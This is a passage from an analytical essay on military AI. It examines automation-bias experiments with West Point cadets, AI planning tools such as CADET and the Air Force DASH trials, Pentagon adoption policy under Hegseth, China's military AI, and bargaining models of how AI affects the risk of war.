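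Political pressure had a clearer effect. +972 Magazine's sources said the military stopped mass-producing junior targets partly because of American pressure and partly because it had destroyed most of the homes it had linked to them. By then, the strikes of the first weeks had already happened. The criticism has continued. In September 2026 *Naza*, a documentary about the targeting methods, won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival, as the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* reports. The military updated its public explanation the following month.

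The harm was therefore considerable, but it came late and fell mostly on people who had no say in the decision. An army has more reason to judge carefully when a mistake will hurt it quickly. American officials rechecked the intelligence on the Chinese ship, but a junior militant's family in Gaza had no comparable power to make anyone recheck a target.

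## Experiments on officers who receive machine advice

Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory depends on people adding something to a machine's prediction. Soldiers' accounts of Lavender and Maven suggest that some officers added very little, but the accounts cover few people and rarely show whether the machine was right. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong and can count how often people notice.

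These experiments test for automation bias, which leads people to accept bad machine advice, and algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject good advice. Both have led to deaths. Two accidents with the Patriot missile system in 2003 killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and partly to an organization that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the combat system of the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification and shot the airliner down.

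### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education.

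All participants saw pictures of aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, the last five of them harder. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" offered advice after the participant answered, and the participant could then change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

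| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows both measure how often people followed bad advice. The second includes rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The third covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. In both rows, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. The estimate for cadets is based on few mistakes and could plausibly be from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but even the top of that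 range is below the public's rate.

The last row is less reliable than it looks. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If cadets rejected correct advice 229 times, they turned down almost 90 percent of it, which is hard to believe. More likely, the researchers counted every time a cadet kept their first answer, including when it was already right. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice of any kind. If the filter wasn't applied, the study can't support its conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as the public to take good advice. Readers can't work out the true rate from the published totals, which don't show how often the first answer was wrong.

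The same problem probably affects the third row, but there it makes the cadets look worse than they were. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer is right. If cadets gave the right first answer more often, as their practice scores suggest, they had more chances to be misled and still made fewer of these mistakes.

### What training may have changed

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but say they can't prove it. All cadets receive some instruction in using AI, and they expect to rely on it in combat. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

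The comparison has several weaknesses. The cadets were volunteers from a selective American academy who earned a little course credit. The public had answered the same questions in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's trust in an AI adviser may well have changed in the three years between the two groups' answers.

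The study's statistics also don't identify the cause. Knowledge of AI, trust in AI and practice scores made no detectable difference once the model included attendance at West Point. The cadets' different results could come from their military training, the way the academy selects them or how seriously they took the survey. To separate these explanations, researchers could give half of a group of new cadets a course on machine advice and test everyone afterwards.

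The earlier survey also suggests that knowledge of AI affects how people use its advice, though not in a simple way. Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the public group in the West Point study. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the rise by arguing that people who know a little overestimate how well they understand AI. If that is right, a short course could make officers trust a machine too much. But changing an answer was often the right choice, because the advice was often correct. Few people were also near the top of the knowledge scale. Only 25 of the survey's participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with 33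 of the 236 cadets.

Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the young public group did. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had passed extensive tests and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the public group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Relying on such a description makes sense if it is accurate, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. An officer who relies on a system's test record therefore depends on the Pentagon's testers, and Hegseth has cut their number.

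### Planning with a machine

Planning a brigade's attack takes hours rather than the seconds needed to identify an aircraft, and it has many acceptable answers rather than one. The Army tested software for this task long before language models existed. The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) expanded a commander's sketch of an operation into as many as 500 detailed actions and estimated losses, supplies and the enemy's reactions. It ran on a laptop in about 20 seconds.

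Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe two trials of CADET, a tool they built. For the first, they took five plans that staff officers had drawn up in Army exercises and used CADET to make plans from the same sketches. A retired officer then changed 2 or 3 percent of the entries in CADET's plans. To hide which plans came from CADET, the team also made copies of the human plans that looked like computer output and copies of CADET's plans with human-looking spelling errors. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, each graded four plans on a scale of 1 to 10.

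CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, a difference well within the range of chance. People familiar with such exercises estimated that each human plan had taken about 16 person-hours. CADET's plans took about 0.4 each, which is 40 times faster but leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch.

The trial was too small to show that the plans were equally good. Each type received about 18 gradings, and grades typically varied by two points either way, so a real difference of one point could easily have gone unnoticed. No one graded CADET's plans before the retired officer edited them, so the trial can't show how much the editing added. It does show that software could do much of a planning staff's detailed work, but a human commander had already supplied much of what the economists call judgment by choosing the basic idea of the operation.

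In the second trial, one team of eight Army officers planned by hand and another used CADET with other software. The officers had 11 to 23 years of service. The assisted team finished much sooner with plans of similar quality, and the observers saw no sign that the software made officers follow a formula. Only one team used each method, so the result could reflect differences between the officers rather than the effect of the software.

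The most useful finding for today's systems is that officers had trouble understanding the machine's plans. CADET presented them in a synchronization matrix, a conventional Army chart with time periods as columns and functions such as maneuver and logistics as rows. Kott and colleagues think the chart works as shorthand for people who have already thought through the plan but is hard for others to follow. A familiar format therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can check the plan. CADET's charts were also unusually detailed, and some judges assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them.

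Newer tools give officers far more options to check. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, in which software companies built planning tools in about two weeks. Henley (2025) reports in the official account of the second experiment that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, with accuracy similar to people's. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output, so in practice the software would also have to select which ones the officer sees.

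In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable. The best of several software tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the scenario, which helps explain why people did so badly.

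These figures compare machines with people, but they don't measure how well people reviewed the machines' plans, which is needed to test the theory. One officer's account suggests that reviewing them may be hard. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that, after the second experiment, he said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep checking plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release issued a few days earlier. The Army is still working on the problem. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a planning tool for use during live operations that has been through only early experiments.

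### When a person makes the answer worse

Civilian research gives clearer evidence on how well people and machines work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough for the average person with AI to beat about 70 percent of people working alone. But in experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the team did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers found this pattern in 2024 with older kinds of AI. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reviews earlier work with a similar result, and adds that novices with a decision aid can do worse than the aid alone, while experts gain little from it.

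In the new analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples themselves. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

The 2024 analysis suggests why teams fall short. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat the better of the two partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger alone, but did worse than the better partner by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A weaker partner can help only by noticing the stronger one's mistakes without overruling too many of its correct answers. Suppose a machine is right 90 times in 100 and an officer catches half of its 10 mistakes. The officer gains 5 correct answers, but wrongly rejecting 5 of the 90 good ones, or one in 18, cancels that gain. The officer has to be more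 accurate when the machine is better. If it is right 97 times in 100, like the best Air Force tool, and the officer still catches half its mistakes, wrongly rejecting about one good answer in 65 cancels the gain.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If striking the wrong building is 20 times as bad as missing a valid target, an officer who stops 5 bad strikes can reject many valid targets and still do more good than harm. Deciding how many valid targets to give up to prevent one bad strike is judgment in the economists' narrow sense, and none of these experiments measured it.

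The results are less damaging to Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory than they first seem, because identifying an aircraft is prediction. A person who repeats the machine's work is a substitute for it, and the theory gives no reason to expect a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the idea that the two can be complements, though they caution that the finding is a correlation. The aircraft results still count against any policy that relies on an officer to catch a strong machine's errors by repeating its task.

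### Judgment that runs out

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that commanders treat judgment, in the wide sense of the word, as a finite resource. Fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete it and rest restores it, so they say a nap can be the right operational decision. An experienced commander uses less judgment on each decision than a novice does. In the economists' model, by contrast, thinking delays the current decision but doesn't reduce the person's ability to make the next one.

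Wood and Rebera describe a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. Their default is not to use an opaque system, one whose workings its users can't see. A commander should hand tasks to it only if she would otherwise expect to run out of judgment and has no better help available. For example, she might let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles and make the other decisions herself. If she ends the day with plenty of judgment left, she delegated too much.

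They give no measurements, but an invented example shows how the idea would limit the number of recommendations one officer can assess. If a careful assessment uses 2 points of the meter and a quick look uses 0.2, an officer who starts the day with 100 points can assess 50 recommendations carefully. If the machine sends 300 and the officer has to look at all of them, quick looks at the rest leave enough points to assess only 22 carefully. That number falls to 5 at 450 recommendations and to zero at 500. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour for a cell of 20 would give each person 500 in a ten-hour shift.

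A decision-support system can therefore require more human judgment instead of less, because someone has to look at each recommendation even to dismiss it. More officers would help, as would rules that remove clear cases before an officer sees them.

The proposal has some weaknesses. A commander who plans to use up nearly all of the day's judgment will have little left for a surprise attack that evening. The people who are most tired may also be the least able to notice it, although Wood and Rebera expect superiors to step in. It also isn't certain that judgment is a stock that runs down with use. Psychologists had a similar theory about self-control, and it did badly when many laboratories tried to reproduce the evidence. Lack of sleep harms decisions, but nobody has shown that officers assess the fiftieth recommendation of the day less well than the fifth because of the 44 in between.

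### What no experiment has tested

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, so the study can't show what happens ten hours into a shift. The harder rounds gave people both less time and a more obscured picture, so the two effects can't be separated. Kahn and colleagues also left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not check the answer for themselves, but officers in combat often can't either.

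Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas Maven marks an object before the officer has formed a view, which probably makes independent checking harder. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best designs prompt people to verify the advice. Explanations from the machine are less certain to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

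The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff reportedly made this error before the Minab strike, when they assumed Maven would flag stale intelligence.

The AI in the survey was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would want. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers may therefore check a system that is wrong once in 100 cases less than the experiment suggests. An enemy would also try to cause mistakes at the worst moment, but no one in these studies was trying to fool the machine.

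Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on sergeants, older officers, members of other services and whole teams. They point out that an army can order its staff to trust a machine too much, which a test of individuals would miss. They think commanders' choices about acceptable confidence explain the reported use of Lavender better than officers' individual bias does.

The Army could run a more realistic test in its own targeting exercises. Organizers could put a few protected sites into a list of several hundred targets, some with outdated files, and record how many of those sites the reviewers reject in the first hour and in the tenth. A second group could work at half the speed, and a third could give its own assessment before seeing the machine's. The organizers would also need to run the software alone on the same list to tell whether the reviewers had improved the results.

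## Whether the need for data and judgment slows rivalry

The need for data and judgment seems like it should slow the military rivalry between states, because an army that has to clean up its data and train its people before AI helps it won't gain a decisive advantage overnight. But slowing could mean at least four things, and some could happen without the others.

| What might slow down or ease | How to measure it | How data and judgment could matter |
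|---|---|---|
| Battle | Time from finding a target to striking it | Each strike waits while someone checks it |
| Usefulness to an army | Years from buying a system to fighting better with it | The benefit waits for good records, training and new methods |
| Buying and fielding | Money spent and systems issued | Governments may see less reason to hurry |
| Danger | Chance that the rivalry ends in war | Attacking first may look less tempting, or both sides may be less sure who is stronger |

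The last row is a risk and not a speed, but it is the main reason to care about the other three.

Battle has sped up where armies used AI to find targets, as the Iran campaign showed, and the Pentagon wants it to move faster still. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI programs that continuously search intelligence systems and give commanders options "within seconds" (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). How long a person then takes to approve a strike depends mostly on the rules. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports, from his service as an Army aviation officer and from interviews, that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

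If software cuts the search for a target from ten minutes to ten seconds and people then take five minutes to clear the strike, the whole process falls from 15 minutes to about five. If they take an hour, it falls only from 70 minutes to about 60. Judgment can therefore slow a battle a great deal, but only as long as a government insists on it. A government can loosen its rules in a day, as Israel did after 7 October, whereas cleaning up data takes years.

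### A strategy built on speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's plans in a memo issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The newest commercial models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, including testing requirements. Commands whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software, each had six months to give a first demonstration.

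In his memo, Hegseth gave each part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalog of its data, and gave anyone who refused a request from the Pentagon's AI office seven days to justify the refusal. He counted two decades of combat records among America's main advantages, but wrote that they are "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit" them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon now treats barriers to data sharing as operational risks. Goldfarb and Lindsay would agree with most of this. The memo also deals with recruiting and keeping technical talent, but it contains no order about teaching officers to weigh a machine's advice.

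The memo does contain one large judgment in the economists' sense, about how bad it would be to field a faulty system compared with fielding a good one late. Hegseth made it once for the whole department, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This prespecified judgment covers very different cases. Speed is probably the right choice for a travel-booking program, which does little harm if it is faulty, but the same ranking of risks applies to targeting programs, whose faults can kill people.

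The 30-day rule also leaves little time for testing. Suppose a new model comes out every four months, the Pentagon adopts each one a month after its release, and a thorough test takes three months from the release date. Soldiers would then use each model for four months, the first two before testing is finished. Waiting for the results would delay adoption by two months, and whether that delay matters depends on the task.

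A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month rule. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it also called for reliable, controllable AI, but made no office responsible for checking and provided no money for it. In May the Pentagon had raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. So the need for data and judgment has not slowed buying, at least in the United States.

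### What the missed deadline shows

Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status. However, other reports describe activity on two of the projects before the deadline. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from a record 133 submissions for Swarm Forge, the drone-swarm project, and scheduled a week of trials in Florida in late June. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the second project launched on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline.

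Launching a project did not meet the memo's requirement, though, which was that the units that would take over each system demonstrate it. Agent Network still had to be tested when the Pentagon announced it. Probably some projects had something to demonstrate by July but the set as a whole did not, though the Pentagon hasn't published enough to confirm this.

It also hasn't explained the delay, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from a lack of data or judgment. Kane and Chaudhry list five shortages that hold back adoption in general. Two of them, computing power and slow security approvals for software on government networks, are problems of procurement and administration. The other three, data, evaluation and skilled staff, are closer to what Goldfarb and Lindsay meant.

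The data shortage is mostly a problem of access. The Pentagon often can't train AI on records from its own operations because its vendor contracts don't give it the right to use them. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI program described the Army's data as "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled, and Steckler adds that the Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. In October 2026, eight months after the deadline for the catalogs, officials said they were still working to make data accessible and reliable, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). One of them was from the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions and is still trying to get its offices to record information the same way.

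This partly supports the theory, since problems with data are delaying a military that badly wants to use them. But Goldfarb and Lindsay listed logistics among the tasks with plentiful data, and the obstacles here are contracts and inconsistent bookkeeping. A determined organization can fix both, so this delay may be shorter than one caused by the nature of war.

Judgment, in the wide sense, is scarce in evaluation and training. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed. Congress authorized three new bodies to help with testing and oversight, but by August their deadlines had passed and none existed.

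The Government Accountability Office found similar problems in a report published on 14 October. The division meant to teach the department to use AI responsibly had filled three of its ten posts in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The auditors also surveyed ten officials building AI weapons and tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

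Shortages like these can stop a system from being useful after the military has paid for it. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defense official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. The captain may have been right to wait, but the Navy got no benefit from the update while he did.

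### Do armies adopt AI faster than companies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organizations are cautious and slow to change how they work. They make an exception for military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, argues that the forces that restrain companies are weak in armies or even work in reverse.

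Companies can decide when to adopt a tool, but an army fears that its enemy will adopt it first, and military leaders can order everyone to use it. Companies also pay for their own mistakes, as when a faulty hiring program leads to lawsuits, while taxpayers pay for failed weapons projects and civilians suffer from bad strikes. Secrecy hides military errors. Few outsiders can check whether a bombed house contained a fighter, whereas a judge will notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation.

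Sullivan also argues that easier prediction can lead to more civilian deaths even when every strike is lawful. Commanders must weigh the expected civilian deaths in each strike against its military value, but this test doesn't add up deaths over a whole campaign or cover the decision about how many targets to hit. If 100 strikes are each expected to kill two civilians, and commanders reasonably judge each one proportionate, the expected total is 200 deaths. If software finds 1,000 such targets and commanders strike them all, the total rises to 2,000 without any single strike breaking the rule.

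Steckler's evidence is the best reply to Sullivan's argument, though Steckler doesn't mention it. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In Iraq in 2006 it teamed helicopters with drones, and a commander said this raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army later paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an aging drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the program until 2025. The Replicator program was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds, largely because of contracting and weak manufacturing.

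Sullivan and Steckler mostly discuss different things. Sullivan's examples are contracts, software accounts and targeting programs, which an army can spread by order. Steckler writes mainly about drones that have to fly with a unit and fit its habits. An army can field AI faster than a company would and still take longer to benefit from it. Kane and Chaudhry similarly fear that without more trained staff and testing, real use will stay limited to a few early-adopting offices.

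Sullivan's claim about weak feedback also depends on the enemy. It fits a war like the one in Gaza, where the side using the software suffers little from its mistakes. In Ukraine, a soldier whose drone fails may die, so soldiers quickly find out which equipment is bad. Asked about the risk of technology that fails at the front, one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and few companies get feedback that fast.

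Peacetime evidence can therefore mislead in either direction. Steckler expects a total war between equals to weaken most of the barriers he describes, especially the cultural, bureaucratic and political ones. Shortages of parts and the work of fitting new systems into units would remain. After the United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. If he is right, armies would learn to use AI much faster during a major war than they do now, but perhaps not fast enough to affect the war's opening months.

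### China's data, machines and officers

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted that China's military had the technical skill, flexible organization and operational experience to use its AI well in wartime, though they thought it might be deploying many weapons that draw on domestic surveillance data. A program can learn from surveillance footage to recognize faces and cars in Chinese cities, but the footage contains little information about how an American destroyer behaves under attack. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam.

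Hegseth's two decades of combat records have a similar weakness. Many come from wars against insurgents who had no air force or navy. These records may help a program find a truck in a desert, but neither country has much data about a war between the two of them, where an advantage would matter most. Both would depend heavily on exercises and simulations until the fighting began, and then on how quickly they could learn from it.

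Chinese military writers have raised some of the same worries. In the country's defense journals, they complain that data is scattered and lacks common standards, and they question whether commanders can trust systems whose workings they can't see. For about a decade, military newspapers have also used the slogan "five incapables" to criticize some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. This self-criticism is partly meant to push units to train harder, so it doesn't measure how good the officers are. But it suggests that China's leaders regard judgment, in the military sense, as a weak point.

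In the economists' terms, the first two items on that list are prediction, which a machine might supply. Weak officers could therefore make AI more attractive to China. Rules that headquarters writes in advance also suit a military that the Communist Party wants to control tightly. The United States gives its officers more discretion, at least in principle, but a commander who might lose funding for an exercise that doesn't use AI has less freedom to decide that a system isn't ready.

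China is also reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", according to Steckler. They learn to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and strike the places where it stores and processes data. If the reports are accurate, the training is good evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that adversaries will attack data, although it doesn't show that the attacks would work. It would also be stronger evidence than anything public from Ukraine, because it targets AI itself.

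Outside analysts disagree about how much to worry about China. Lindsay thinks people can probably discount simple scenarios of Chinese military dominance through AI, because power doesn't follow directly from data, computing and algorithms. Steckler worries more about manufacturing. Chinese companies sell over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, and American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. A manufacturer told him that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. These views are compatible if data and judgment affect how well each drone is used while parts limit how many there are. A shortage of parts could limit American drones long before a shortage of judgment does.

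### An advantage that comes late and is hard to copy

The strongest case that complementarity slows rivalry is that an advantage in AI comes late and is hard to copy. If an army needs years to turn software into fighting power, a government gains little by rushing, and its rivals have time to respond. A rival that steals a design still has to build an organization that can use it well. This fits two theories that Steckler builds on. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on organizational change as well as money, and Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it.

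Weapons can be copied quickly. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. Its maker, a small company, won a contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. If hardware spreads that fast, a lasting advantage has to come from something slower to copy, such as labeled footage or experienced units.

However, the same two features can make states hurry, because falling behind is more frightening when catching up takes years. Suppose an army can buy a drone in one year but needs six more to learn to fight with it. A government that fears a war in seven years has to start buying now. If learning took one year, it could wait five. Steckler himself reasons this way, warning that a major war may come too soon for the needed changes and urging the Pentagon to act immediately.

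The need for data and judgment has also given rival states more to compete over. Hegseth's memo called for special pay to attract technical staff, and in June 2026 the Pentagon began recruiting young specialists for two-year terms in a program called "War Force", according to Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*. Kane and Chaudhry say getting a security clearance takes most of a year, so a recruit who arrived without one could spend much of the two years unable to do classified work. Steckler wants Washington to do more to attract foreign talent because researchers from China increasingly choose to work in China. Ukraine bargains with allies over its footage.

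New organizations are appearing quickly too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that in December 2026 Pentagon officials set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A dedicated command could shorten the learning period, since the Army's drones suffered from belonging to helicopter units that didn't want them. It could also add another office that has to agree with the others.

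### Power, costs, demands and uncertainty

The danger of the rivalry depends on more than its speed. Lindsay examined that danger in 2024 with the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred. In this model, AI can change each side's power, the costs of fighting, what the sides demand, and how uncertain they are, all at once.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units. State A would win a war half the time, and a war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A, so A accepts any deal that gives it at least 40. Fighting is also worth 40 to B, so B will let A have up to 60. Both states therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs A *a* and B *b*, both states will accept a deal that gives A between 100*p* − *a* and 100*p* +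 *b*.

If AI raises A's chance of winning to 60 percent, the range moves to between 50 and 70. If B knows this, it gives up more territory and there is still no war. Lindsay concludes that a known shift in power could make war less likely and coercion more successful.

AI can lower or raise the cost of war. If robots replace soldiers on both sides and each side's cost falls from 10 to 5, the bargaining range at even odds shrinks to between 45 and 55, leaving less room for a deal. If AI instead makes each side better at destroying the other's forces, costs rise and the range widens. Lower costs also make threats less convincing. A state that sends only machines may be doing so because they work best or because it is unwilling to suffer losses, and its enemy can't tell which. The enemy may then attack civilians instead of fighting robots. Lindsay cites evidence that militants hit by drone strikes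 tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

AI changes what states demand. If chips, data and skilled people bring military power, states have more reason to fight for control of them. Lindsay's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company at the center of the supply chain for advanced chips, which may make Taiwan more important to the United States. He considers deciding what is worth killing and dying for the highest form of judgment, and he doesn't think AI can do it. But the need for human judgment doesn't protect against this kind of war, because people can decide that a chip factory is worth fighting over.

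Uncertainty about who would win can prevent a deal even when some division would leave both sides better off than war. With the original costs of 10 each, suppose A believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning while B thinks A's chance is only 45 percent. A insists on at least 60 and B offers at most 55, so no division satisfies both. A deal fails when the gap between the two estimates, in percentage points, exceeds the combined cost of war, and here the gap is 25 and the cost is 20. If AI lowered the cost to 5 each, a gap of just over 10 points would be enough to prevent a deal.

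Complementarity probably makes this problem worse. Foreign observers can count tanks, drones, contracts and software accounts much more easily than well-kept records or officers who know when to reject a machine's advice. The more strength depends on these things, the harder it is to see from outside. Armies also mislead observers. The US Army was still publishing papers in 2024 that praised the Apache and Shadow pairing, months after announcing that it would end the program. A foreign officer who believed them would have feared a capability that American units were leaving at home.

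Lindsay adds that many uses of AI depend on surprise, so an army can't show them to an enemy without losing the benefit. Secrecy is also growing for other reasons. The January strategy has classified annexes, and after the Pentagon renamed its AI office in 2026, experts urged it to publish as much as the old office did, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

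Overestimating one's own drones is more likely to lead to war than overestimating a rival's. If B overestimates A's drones, B thinks A is more likely to win and offers more, so war becomes less likely, although B may also spend more on weapons. If A overestimates its own drones, A demands more than B will give. In the example, suppose A's real chance is 55 percent, but A believes it is 70 because it trusted a vendor's figures. An honest test would have lowered A's estimate to 55, reducing the gap with B to 10 points and making a deal possible. A military that skips evaluation to move faster therefore risks bad strikes, and its government may also enter a crisis too sure of winning.

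The model is simple, and Lindsay doubts its assumption that states are rational and well informed. The model also suggests a limit on the danger. The gap between two estimates can't exceed 100 points, so if the two sides expect a war to cost them more than 100 units in total, there is always a deal that both prefer to war. The prospect of nuclear war between the United States and China could easily raise the cost that high. The gap matters more in a clash that both governments expect to stay small, such as the boarding of a ship. The United States came close to such a clash in 2026, when a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese cargo led it to put aircraft in the air.

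## Whether general AI can supply the judgment

The need for data and judgment can hold back a rivalry only as long as machines can't meet it. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about programs that each learn to make one kind of prediction, and the systems that armies now buy do much more. Stronger AI could weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument by learning people's preferences well enough to predict their decisions, by doing the sense-making that officers call judgment, and by needing less data about each task because it can reason from general knowledge or simulations.

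Goldfarb has revised part of his view. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, he said he had not anticipated how quickly language and computer code would become prediction problems. *Prediction Machines* told managers to look for the prediction problems in their organizations, but he no longer thinks people use AI that way. He still expects data and judgment to matter.

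### Predicting what a commander would decide

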